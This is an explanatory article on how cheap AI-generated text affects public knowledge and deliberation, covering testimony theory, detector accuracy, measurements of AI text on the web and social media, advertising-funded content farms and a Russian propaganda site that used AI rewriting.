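# How mass AI-generated text affects public knowledge and collective deliberation

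## What public knowledge depends on, and what cheap text changes

Public epistemics are the ways a society forms, checks and shares beliefs about public matters, such as whether a vaccine works, what a minister promised or how many people oppose a new road. Much of this happens in writing. News reports, official statistics, letters to representatives and arguments on social media all contribute to collective deliberation, the exchange of reasons and information by which a group reaches public decisions. Until recently, people had to write nearly all of this text themselves. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to have a computer write it, and a large share of new public text now comes wholly or partly from machines. AI-generated text is text worded mainly by a language model. Mixed text has some passages by a person and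 others by a model.

Researchers disagree about how much harm this causes, and some see a benefit. Their disagreement is easier to follow with some idea of how people learn about public affairs.

### Knowledge at second hand

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that philosophers use the word "testimony" for any case of one person telling another something, not only in court. Citizens get most of their knowledge of public matters this way, and much of their everyday knowledge too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady's observation that many people have never seen a baby born, examined the circulation of the blood or read a fair sample of their country's laws. David Hume, in a passage cited in Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), thought no kind of reasoning was "more common,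 more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony.

Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on more testimony. But hardly anyone has the time or means to confirm for themselves what they hear about history or medicine. Non-reductionists hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have reason for doubt, which seems to entitle them to believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the dispute open.

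The two theories lead to much the same worry about public text. If readers need reasons to trust a source, competent, professional prose used to be a weak reason, and it is weaker now that anyone can easily generate it. If readers may trust by default, knowing that many apparent reports have no reporter behind them gives them a reason to doubt even the honest ones.

A public that relies on testimony needs reports that people can trace and check. Few readers ever check a newspaper story about a flooded town, but someone could do so by contacting the named reporter, the newspaper or the town's residents. Science has worked in a similar way. Physics World's *In the age of AI we must double down on the skills* recalls that readers could once trace an idea back to human authors who bore the consequences of fraud, and warns that readers may one day have to ask whether the authors or the experiments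 ever existed.

The public also needs honest signals of what its members think. Elections supply one every few years. Between elections, officials and citizens judge opinion from letters, petitions, comment threads and consultations, which give a skewed picture even when every participant is sincere. Under the US notice-and-comment procedure, a federal agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and must answer the significant ones. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's early days, points out that commenters are not a representative sample and that agencies look to them mainly for facts and technical argument. But if officials cannot tell valid comments from malicious ones, they may treat every comment as possibly fake and discount them all. The essay calls this outcome a "pooling equilibrium", a term from game theory.

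Lastly, people who disagree need some evidence that both sides accept, such as a vote count, a court transcript or a recording of a speech. This evidence is part of the shared information environment, meaning the sources, facts and standards of evidence that people who disagree still have in common. Without it, people trying to decide what to do end up arguing about what happened. Many of the beliefs people share are ordinary. When Queen Elizabeth II died, for example, people quickly accepted that she had. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, attribute most such beliefs to trust in journalists and scientists whose positions converge. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, considers the slow erosion of this shared environment a greater risk than any single fake.

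### How a language model writes, and what it costs

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers break an enormous quantity of human writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust billions of numbers inside the program until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next. Further training gets the model to follow instructions. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software adds one of the likely ones to the text, and the process repeats until the text is complete. No step in this loop checks a sentence against the facts, and Brookings explains that a model is neither a lookup table nor an encyclopedia. Consumer chatbots now typically search the web as well (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*). They can therefore draw on real sources, but their prose is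 equally smooth when they have none.

Sellers charge by the token, and prices have fallen sharply. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a 600-fold drop in the price per million input tokens, from $60 for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for Google's much better Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Prices for the most advanced models have not fallen as steadily, but a passable article does not need one of those models. OpenAI charges $0.50 per million output tokens for a small model called GPT-6 Luna. At that price, an 800-word article of roughly 1,100 tokens costs about a twentieth of a cent, and $1,000 buys about 1.8 million articles. The same article costs between four and five cents with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists at $40 per million output tokens. Models that reason before they write use extra tokens, which can multiply these costs several times, but the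 costs are still trivial compared with a writer's wage.

The time people save matters as much. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* collects evidence on 50 kinds of message that AI has made almost effortless to produce, including letters to elected officials, op-ed submissions and freedom-of-information requests. In one example, a California cybersecurity firm cut the time to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds.

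Text is now close to free, but people's capacity to read it has not grown. Shah (2026), in *An Epidemic of Writing, a Famine of Reading*, compares this to the history of food, where abundance brought its own diseases. A case involving a Sydney car park shows the scale of the mismatch. Until May 2026, the city council had never received more than 800 submissions on a development application. Then the operators of a go-kart track, whose lease was at risk, appealed for help on social media, and their supporters used AI to help them send 3,682. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* reports the operator's count of 345,000 words, or 45 days of reading for council staff. That time seems high, since an ordinary reader could read that many words in about 24 hours, though staff also have to sort and weigh the submissions. At Luna's prices, a model could generate that much text for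 about 23 cents.

Machines can read as well as write, of course, and a model could summarise those submissions for even less. That helps with sorting. It helps less with checking, because to find out whether a described event took place someone usually has to consult a record, ring a witness or visit the site, and no amount of skill with the text itself replaces that. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, sets out the problem for scientific papers, and the reasoning carries over to public text. An author pays once to produce a text, while every reader who wants to verify it pays separately. Let *v* be the cost of verifying one text, *N* the number of texts, and *C* the total effort a community can spend on verification. The community can keep up as long as

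*v* × *N* ≤ *C*.

When writing takes less effort, people produce more text but gain little extra time to check it. If the number of texts rises tenfold and the total time spent checking them stays the same, each text gets, on average, a tenth of the scrutiny. The effort of writing used to limit the number of texts, and so served as a rough filter.

Ma doubts that better AI will restore the balance by itself. People who gain from plausible but worthless text can keep using unreliable models even as the best ones improve. Better models also let one person produce many more texts, and someone still has to check each one, even with better verification tools.

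### Four things that people confuse

People who complain about AI text often conflate four properties: that a text is false, that a machine wrote it, that its author disguises their identity, and that there is too much of it. A text can have any one of these without the others.

Suppose a retired engineer writes to the local paper, under his own name and in his own words, that the town bridge dates from 1931, when it actually dates from 1913. The false date is the only thing wrong with his letter.

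In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* ran an opinion article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller. After readers grew suspicious, he confirmed that he had used AI. The paper's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended him by comparing AI to the ghostwriters whom politicians and chief executives hire. *The Atlantic* replied with a parody of Gigot and disclosed in an editor's note that the AI model Claude had generated it in his style. *看什么都像AI，而且好像来不及了* (2026), in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, recounts the exchange. The parody was a single, openly labelled article that nobody could mistake for Gigot's sincere opinion. Druckenmiller's article is harder to judge because he put his real name to it and stood by it, but readers learned about the AI only afterwards. Gigot and his critics were in effect arguing over whether that counts as disguising the text's origin.

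People can disguise who is speaking without using AI. A landlord's agent who writes an accurate letter about the cost of repairs and signs it "a tenant" misleads readers only about who wrote it. When someone pays for or organises such activity to make it look like spontaneous public opinion, it is called astroturfing. This was already possible on a very large scale years before ChatGPT. In the US Federal Communications Commission's rulemaking on net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike), millions of comments bore the names of people who did not exist or had not sent them.

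An excessive volume of text can be entirely honest. Advocacy groups have long drafted letters for their members to send to an agency, and thousands send them sincerely and under their own names. Unlike the other three properties, excessive volume does not belong to any single text, and it depends on who has to read the letters. A ministry might easily handle a number of letters that would paralyse a parish council.

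The properties often occur together, and everyday language encourages people to treat them as one. The popular term "AI slop", as Columbia's Institute of Global Politics notes in *"AI Slop" and the Information Ecosystem*, refers to both the perceived low quality of such material and its overwhelming volume. Remedies, however, tend to address one property at a time. A fact-checker can correct the date of the bridge but can do nothing about 10,000 sincere form letters. A notice that AI wrote an article doesn't help readers judge whether the article is true.

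### Pollution, attention or voice

People who study cheap text start from different places, and much of their disagreement goes back to the starting point.

Some people see mass AI-generated text as pollution of a common resource. The publisher of a careless machine-written article gains advertising income or a longer list of publications, while everyone who searches the same web has to sift through the result. No single article does noticeable damage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes this as an "accumulative" risk, in which many small decisions erode the shared information environment, though each seems rational to the person making it. Ma calls the scientific version "epistemic pollution", a term that covers lazy and negligent work as well as fraud. This view assumes that the bad material gets into what people rely on, since a page that nobody opens does very little harm.

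Simon and Altay, who belong to the second school and write about elections, argue that observers have overestimated generative AI's influence on election outcomes. Persuading large numbers of people is hard with any tool, and audiences are difficult to reach when they already have far more to read and watch than they have time for. A voter whose day was full before ChatGPT does not read ten times as much because ten times as much exists. The fixed capacity for reading that Shah describes, which worries the first school, is therefore a kind of protection in the second school's view. That protection depends largely on readers being free to ignore things, as someone scrolling through the news is. It does little for an agency that must answer every significant comment.

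Others focus on how AI helps people write. Some people have always found it easier than others to write a formal letter to an authority, and AI narrows that gap. Schmitz and colleagues identify three burdens of dealing with government: learning the rules, complying with them, and bearing the emotional toll of repeated contact with officials. AI can reduce all three. Brookings gives the example of a person who supports a proposed rule on fireworks because fireworks frighten small children and pets, and who can now turn that thought into an organised comment. RadicalxChange, which campaigns for wider public participation, objects to fees and caps on submissions because they shut out people who can now express their views with AI's help, as well as bots. It regards the pile of submissions in Sydney as a sign that the council lacks capacity. This argument has some merit, but making a letter easier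 to write does little for the sender if the office receiving it has stopped reading. Brookings also warns that more comments do not necessarily lead to better rules.

### Routes of harm

Mass AI-generated text could damage public knowledge in several ways. Machine-written news can fill search results and social feeds with reports that no reporter vouches for. Some of it comes from AI content farms, websites that publish large volumes of AI-generated articles with little human oversight, for advertising income or propaganda. Readers may come to believe false claims or disbelieve true ones. People who consult the same few models may drift towards the same opinions and wording, so that agreement among a thousand people provides only as much information as agreement among far fewer independent people. Astroturfers can also invent supporters. Public bodies may receive more submissions than they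 can handle. Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for surges that happen because AI makes submissions easy to produce. Once everybody knows that fabrication is easy, people embarrassed by true evidence can dismiss it as fake, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend.

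## How much public text is machine-written

The harm these routes can do depends partly on how much AI-generated text there is. In August 2026, about a quarter of web pages with a reasonable amount of text contained some text that AI had written or edited. The share is higher among newly published pages, and it was much lower on the discussion site Reddit in the years up to 2024. These figures are all estimates. Unless a model's maker has hidden a watermark (a statistical pattern in the word choices) in its output, researchers have to rely on detectors, which are programs that estimate from the wording alone whether a text is AI-generated, and allow for their mistakes.

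### How detectors work and fail

Trained detectors, such as Pangram's, learn from large sets of human and AI-generated texts which patterns of wording are typical of each. Binoculars, a free detector, needs no such examples. It runs a text through two related language models and computes the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable each word is given the words before it. It then divides this by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are according to the other. Language models tend to pick probable words, so a low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

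Both methods produce a score, and the user chooses the cut-off. A stricter cut-off leads to fewer false accusations against human writers but misses more AI text. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) cites tests in which cutting Binoculars' false positive rate (the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags) from 5% to 1% raised the share of AI text it missed from 20% to 27%.

Detectors miss more AI-generated text when it is short. On one dataset, Binoculars missed 4% of AI texts that were 256 tokens long and 20% of those that were 128 tokens long. Detectors can also mistake very famous human-written texts for AI output. He and Govindan's system flagged a site that hosts the Bible, which is so common in training data that language models predict its wording easily.

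New models are a bigger problem. When He and Govindan developed their system in mid-2025, it recognised nearly all the sites they had generated with the website builder Wix. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, the system missed all 67 of the new sites they made with it. It also missed every test site they generated with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector recognised all the new Wix sites, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars, so large studies tend to use cheaper and weaker tools.

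Detectors that are accurate on test data can be less accurate on web pages. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) adjusted Open Pangram, a free version of Pangram's detector, to flag 1% of the human-written texts in a standard test set. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language, probably because website templates triggered false positives. Detectors also disagree about text that people wrote together with AI. In a set of such essays and scientific texts, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars flagged 34%.

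Detectors may also wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that a detector OpenAI built for its 2019 model GPT-2 flagged 1.9% of posts by Reddit users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users. The gap is small, and the detector was one of the worst that He and Govindan tried, so this is weak evidence about current tools.

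### What a flag is worth

Researchers who know a detector's error rates can correct for them. Let *p* be the true share of AI text in a collection, *s* the share of AI texts that the detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate. The share of texts it flags, *q*, combines the AI texts it catches with the human texts it flags by mistake:

*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

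*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose a detector flags 10% of the documents in a collection and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If it catches 90% of AI-written documents, their true share is (10 − 1) / (90 − 1), or about 10%. If it catches only half, their true share is about 18%.

The formula gives the AI-generated share of the whole collection, but the reliability of any single flag depends on how common AI text is and on the detector's false positive rate. Take 10,000 texts of which 9% are AI-generated, and a detector that catches 90% of AI text with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 810 of the 900 AI texts and wrongly flags about 9 of the 9,100 human ones, so about 99% of its flags are right. Suppose instead that only 0.5% of the texts are AI-generated and the false positive rate is 1%. The detector then catches 45 of the 50 AI texts but wrongly flags about 100 of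 the 9,950 human ones, so only about 31% of its flags are right.

The correction still works in the second case. The detector flags 1.445% of the texts, and (1.445 − 1) / (90 − 1) gives the true share of 0.5%. So a detector can be used to estimate the share of machine-written text accurately even when most of its flags are wrong, but this requires an accurate estimate of its false positive rate. Assuming a rate of 1.2% instead of 1% would give a share of about 0.3%.

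People still often use AI detectors to judge individual writers. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The writer denies using AI. Visokay and colleagues, who recount the case, warn against giving such scores too much authority. To interpret this score, the organisers would need to know how often the detector wrongly flags literary fiction and roughly how many entrants use AI.

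### Three measurements of the web

The largest study, by Visokay and colleagues, sampled Common Crawl, a public archive that copies a large part of the web about once a month. It estimated that 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, used the same archive and found signs of AI in only 10% of English pages in July 2026, but in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also found 35%, among websites newly published by mid-2025.

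| Study | Sample | Period | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, with at least 500 characters of main text | January 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English, corrected for errors | 23.6% of pages |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages | January 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 10% of all pages, 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
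| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per site, with a target of 10,000 a month | August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3, uncorrected | 35% of new sites |
| He and Govindan | 117,069 sites with at least 15 pages of English prose | January 2020 to July 2026 | Binoculars, combined across 15 pages per site | 20.9% of the newest sites are mostly AI text |

Most of the difference between 10% and 35% comes from the age of the pages. Old pages stay online, and a page from 2015 can hardly contain text written by ChatGPT. The two 35% figures are less comparable than they seem, because Pew Research Center's covers everything published over nearly four years, while Dolezal and colleagues' covers only what was new in early 2025. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew's notes on method, and those pages are not a random subset of the web.

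Visokay and colleagues found more than twice as much AI text as Pew in the same archive in the same summer, a gap that age can't explain. Part of the gap exists because they left out pages with little main text, such as menus and login screens, and Pew did not. This filter removed about 42% of the archive. AI text is also twice as common on long pages (30.2%) as on short ones (15.2%). Visokay and colleagues calculate that without the filter, the same detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages, which is still above Pew's 10%. The gap is harder to explain because Pew looked only at English pages and should have found more AI text as a result. Visokay and colleagues found it on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English. Correcting Pew's figure for detector errors would raise it, but probably by only a few points.

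The 23.6% estimate is less certain than its precision suggests. Visokay and colleagues refitted their statistical model in many ways, and most versions gave between 22% and 24%. But when they let the detector's false positive rate change gradually over time in a small pilot, the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%. Binoculars was meant as an independent check, but it did little better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram. The studies by Pew and by Dolezal and colleagues also used Pangram's software, so any weakness in it could affect all three.

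The rise in machine-written text is hard to doubt. In Pew's samples of pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes have become about twice as frequent since 2023, and words that AI models overuse, such as "delve" and "testament", have more than doubled. Some of this increase may come from people picking up habits from the AI text they read. But Visokay and colleagues also ran Pangram's newest commercial detector on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged only two as AI-generated.

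### Where the AI text is

Most of the growth has happened on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a site. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the roughly 900 highest-ranked sites, which include WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. It appeared on 27.5% of pages on the lowest-ranked 90% of sites, many of which belong to small businesses such as dog walkers and pizza restaurants. The share was about 6% on official and academic addresses (.gov and .edu), compared with 29.5% on .com.

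These totals include pages that a person wrote and AI only edited. In a narrower study, He and Govindan measured how many sites consist mostly of AI-generated prose, with little human input. Their system scores 15 pages from each site and classifies the site by the spread of the scores, so that mistakes on single pages matter less. In tests, it missed 1.5% of AI-dominated sites, compared with about 15% when it scored only one page per site. It wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites.

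Among sites whose sampled pages Common Crawl first captured in late 2022, 2.0% consisted mostly of AI text. The share was 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and 20.9% for 2026. He and Govindan suspect that Binoculars is missing text from newer models. Given what happened with the new Wix sites, they are probably right, and the true share is likely higher.

About 80% of these sites had a clear financial purpose, such as advertising or selling a service, compared with 60% of other sites. Many belong to real plumbers, clinics and repair firms that want articles on their pages. In one of the more cynical cases, a single advertising account collected the income from 18 sites on subjects such as eggs, with more than 290,000 posts between them. Each site credited all its articles to a single invented author.

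### Social media

Studies of web archives mostly miss social media, because archives can't get past logins and most posts are too short for detectors. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined 51 large Reddit communities from January 2022 to December 2024. It analyzed the 9 million comments, out of 38 million, that had at least 250 tokens, and counted a comment as AI-generated only if the detector Fast-DetectGPT gave that a probability of at least 99%. By this strict standard, AI text was marginal. It never exceeded 1.28% of monthly comments in the politics community, and about 2% of active users produced all of it.

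The highest monthly share, 8.46%, came from a community for teenagers in February 2023, but this figure is doubtful because the detector had flagged comments there even before ChatGPT existed. Many of those comments were repetitive and unpunctuated. La Cava and colleagues attribute them to older text generators, but some teenagers write that way. However, the strict cut-off must have excluded a lot of AI text, since relaxing it to 95% doubled the overall estimate. La Cava and colleagues also cite a study that found AI text in about 2.5% of Reddit posts up to mid-2024, and in roughly 40% of contributions to the blogging platform Medium and the question-and-answer site Quora.

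*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares how the prevalence of machine-written comments changed in communities where people ask for information and in other communities. Machine-written comments did not build up faster in the information-seeking communities and, if anything, fell by 5.7% relative to the others. Because this is a relative measure, both groups could still have gained AI text at the same pace.

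LinkedIn, by contrast, shows signs of a large change in how people write. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) covers 995,629 posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026. A detector that measures how heavily AI has edited a text scored these posts 0.91 standard deviations higher than posts from 2012 to 2022, which puts the average recent post above roughly four-fifths of the older ones. This difference doesn't translate into a percentage of AI-written posts.

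### What people actually read

All these counts treat a page that nobody opens the same as one with a million readers. Visokay and colleagues' rankings allow a rough adjustment, because PageRank approximates the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. Weighting their results by PageRank gives an AI share of about 16% to 21%, compared with 23.6% when all pages count equally. Real readers don't click at random, though, and they spend much of their time on platforms that the archive doesn't cover.

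Search results are closer to what people see. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan sent Bing 10,000 how-to questions, using titles from the advice site wikiHow. Of the sites they could classify in the results, 13.6% were mostly AI text, and 44% of the questions had at least one such site in the top ten. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others (a median position of 12, against 11). AI search engines write an answer and cite web pages for it. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram's detector rated 15.2% of 19,154 pages cited by such engines as highly likely to be AI-generated.

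These figures measure different things, but a reasonable guess from them is that AI wrote about a sixth of the longer texts people come across on the open web. None of the studies recorded what people read. Some evidence suggests that readers don't avoid AI text. On LinkedIn, posts with more AI writing tended to get more engagement. La Cava and colleagues compared the votes that AI and human comments received in 102 combinations of community and month. They found a consistent difference in 26, and the AI comments did better in 25 of those. They adjusted only roughly for topic and not at all for the author's popularity, so the AI wording may not be the reason.

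### Has the web become worse?

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common complaints about AI text. They chose a measure for each one, calculated it for every monthly sample, and checked whether it rose or fell with the share of AI text. They also asked 853 US adults about the complaints, and about 300 people answered each question. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of seeing a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relationship. The researchers treated values below 0.05 as significant.

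| Complaint | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI share | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 (*p* = 0.004) | 60.9% |
| False information is more common | Share of factual claims that human checkers refuted | −0.19 (*p* = 0.27) | 75.1% |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | Share of pages that software rated as positive | 0.56 (*p* = 0.0003) | 72.0% |
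| Articles link to fewer sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 (*p* = 0.48) | 69.9% |
| Texts are longer but contain less | How far a compression program could shrink the text | −0.02 (*p* = 0.89) | 60.7% |
| Individual styles are disappearing | Overlap in three-character sequences between pages | 0.24 (*p* = 0.17) | 83.0% |

Only the complaints about ideas and cheerfulness passed this test. Anything else that rose steadily over those 33 months would also correlate with the AI share, so direct comparisons between pages are better evidence. Pages with AI text were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than pages without it, but both groups had very low similarity scores (0.070 and 0.053, where 1 would mean identical), and the web remains extremely varied. The difference in tone is much larger, with an average positivity score of 0.70 for pages with AI text and 0.34 for other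 pages.

The other four tests found no significant effect, but they don't show that there is none. With so few months of data, a correlation had to reach about a third to count as significant. The correlation for style, the complaint that most people agreed with, was in the expected direction but too weak to be significant. Three-character sequences are also a crude measure of style.

The finding on false statements has attracted the most attention but has the weakest evidence. An AI model picked out up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people checked them against outside sources. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that each person checked five articles, for a total of about 250. That is seven or eight articles a month, too few to detect anything but a very large rise in errors. The test also counted only claims that the checkers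 could clearly refute. Jonas Dolezal, who was surprised by the result, suggested that AI could be adding claims that nobody can check.

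## Machine-written news

Some machine-written news comes from websites that exist only to earn advertising money or spread propaganda, and some from established newspapers, whose reporters and guest writers use AI and rarely tell readers. The websites are more widely discussed, but French audience figures suggest that people spend very little time on them, so AI use at newspapers may have more effect on what the public knows.

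### How a content farm works

AI content farms have no reporters, so they take their stories from outlets that do. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has tracked these sites since early 2024 for the news outlet Next. He found that their articles were often translations of pieces from sites such as Politico and Euronews, or AI paraphrases of other journalists' work. Operators paraphrase to avoid accusations of duplicate content, as Jordaan explains in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (2026).

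Software can collect, rewrite and publish news stories automatically. In 2024 a reporter at 404 Media paid a freelancer $365.63 for a site that did this with ChatGPT. The site published 53 articles in one day, in perfect English and, as far as the reporter could tell, without errors. An analyst at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, created a similar site for $100, according to the company's *Watch Out*.

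The site also has to look like a news outlet. Some operators choose a bland name, such as Times Business News. Others take over a name that already has readers. DoubleVerify, a firm that detects advertising fraud, found a single group running more than 200 AI-generated sites, many at web addresses whose previous owners had let the registration lapse. One had belonged to a financial blogger who died, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026). Brown Brothers Media bought working publications on subjects such as space travel and parenting, then filled them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month. Harrison Dupré and Christian report in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (2026) that the company claimed 50 million page views a month, a figure that outsiders can't easily check. The company stopped publishing, at least temporarily, after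 their investigation, they write in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026).

Most visitors reach these sites through Google, especially through Discover, its feed of recommended articles. Manach says that in the summer of 2025, almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most were AI-generated. He has also seen 500 articles a day appear under one journalist's name, including several versions of the same story to improve the odds that a recommendation algorithm would pick one.

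Content farms then earn money from advertising. Most of it is programmatic, meaning that software places the ads without anyone at the advertiser choosing the site, so well-known brands fund content farms unintentionally. Flynn and Fischer (2026) report in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* that monthly ad requests to AI slop pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. These figures overstate the growth in readers if pages now carry more ads or refresh them more often.

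### Why a few readers are enough

A page makes a profit once its advertising income exceeds its production cost. Let *c* be the cost of producing the page, *a* the number of ads a typical visitor sees, and *r* the income from showing one ad. The number of visitors needed to cover the cost is

*n* = *c* / (*a* × *r*).

The group that DoubleVerify found spent less than $2.25 on each article page, probably mostly on images, since the text costs a fraction of a cent. Its articles were slideshows of up to 56 slides, with up to eight ads on each, according to BestMediaInfo, and the group instructed the model to put the most shocking points on the first few slides. If advertisers pay $1 for every 1,000 ads shown, a visitor who clicks through all 56 slides sees 448 ads and earns the site about 45 cents, so the page needs about five such visitors to cover its cost. If everyone leaves after five slides,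 having seen 40 ads, it needs 57 visitors. A newspaper that showed each visitor 40 ads beside a story that cost $200 to report would need 5,000.

Real income varies, because the ads refresh every few seconds but many spaces go unsold. Manach says that two operators earned more than $2 million in three months from one English-language site on Discover. Readers had spent a long time on a misleading article to scrutinise it and complain, and Google's algorithm counted that time as a sign that they liked it.

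Content farms also have a source of income that needs no readers. Waugh explains in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (2025) that operators sell "backlinks", or links to other websites, to businesses that want to improve their own search rankings.

### Counting the farms

NewsGuard publishes the best-known count of machine-written news sites. Its analysts found the first 49 in April 2023 and published the result in May. The count more than doubled within weeks, reached 3,006 by March 2026, and had risen to 3,749 when Jordaan wrote in July 2026.

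These figures don't form a consistent series because NewsGuard changed its definition and its method. In 2023, analysts searched for phrases that chatbots often produce, then used software to confirm that a site was mostly or entirely AI-generated, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. This method mainly caught operators who had left a chatbot's error messages in their articles. Now Pangram's detector flags suspicious sites, and NewsGuard's analysts check them and remove false positives.

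Under the current definition, which Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues set out in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, a site counts if there is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of its content, there is strong evidence that it publishes this content without significant human oversight, an average reader could assume that human journalists wrote the articles, and the site does not clearly disclose otherwise. The 2023 standard of "mostly or entirely" was stricter than "a substantial portion", so some of the growth may come from the looser wording, as well as from the better detector.

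NewsGuard also benefits commercially when people worry about unreliable sites. It sells its reliability ratings to AI companies and to advertisers, who use them to avoid certain sites, as Sibarium recounts in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (2026). That article, in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, accuses NewsGuard of rating Chinese propaganda above many American outlets, though this has little bearing on NewsGuard's count of content farms. In March 2026 NewsGuard said that this count was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. The rise to 3,749 by mid-July works out at only about 190 a month, unless the later figure was already out of date.

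Still, NewsGuard's total is probably much too low. Manach has found about 15,000 sites in French alone, although he includes sites that are only partly AI-generated. He considers AI detectors too unreliable, so he instead checks whether the named journalists exist, how many articles they publish a day, and which other sites share the same owner or advertising account. This last check showed that fewer than 300 operators launched more than three-quarters of the sites, so the number of sites greatly overstates the number of operators.

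### How many people read them

Médiamétrie, which measures French media audiences, records the browsing of a panel of 20,000 people. At Next's request, it looked at sites from Manach's list that had been among Discover's 1,000 most recommended. In October 2025 these sites reached 15.7 million people, about a quarter of the population, and together they would have ranked as the country's eighth-largest news site. But the figures for an average day in Krug and Manach's *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (2025) show that most people hardly read them.

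| Average day in October 2025 | News sites | AI-generated news sites |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 17.3 million | 1.7 million |
| Time per visitor | 11 min 14 s | 1 min 15 s |
| Pages opened | 170.8 million | 4.4 million |

People in France spent about 1% as much time on these content farms as on news sites, as estimated by multiplying visitors by time spent per visitor. The farms do not seem to be replacing ordinary news for most of their visitors, since 84% of the people who opened one on a given day also visited a news site that day, compared with 36% of all internet users. About three-quarters of the farms' daily audience is 50 or over.

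The audience had grown to 23 million people a month by April 2026, according to GESTE's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026). Part of the rise may be because the list now also included sites that Microsoft's MSN portal recommended. Visitors still opened only a third as many pages as they did on traditional news sites.

These numbers support Simon and Altay's view that making text easier to produce does not create more attention. But time spent may understate the effect of a false headline, which takes only a few seconds to read. Manach watched one operator publish thousands of articles a day, including false reports that supermarkets were selling carcinogenic meat.

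### Propaganda sites

A propaganda site can run at a loss as long as its sponsor is satisfied. The best evidence on how AI helps such sites comes from DCWeekly, which posed as an American news outlet with entirely fictional journalists. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. The site was meant to give invented stories a respectable-looking source. One story, which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress. Most of the site's other articles probably served to make it look real.

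Until September 2023 the operators copied these other articles almost word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media, and to score stories for importance. The change is easy to date because the operators sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes. According to one note, the article favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively, as instructed.

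Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared 22,889 articles from before and after the site's switch to AI. With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period before the switch. A comparison with the two months just before the switch, when the site had slowed down, would have overstated the increase.

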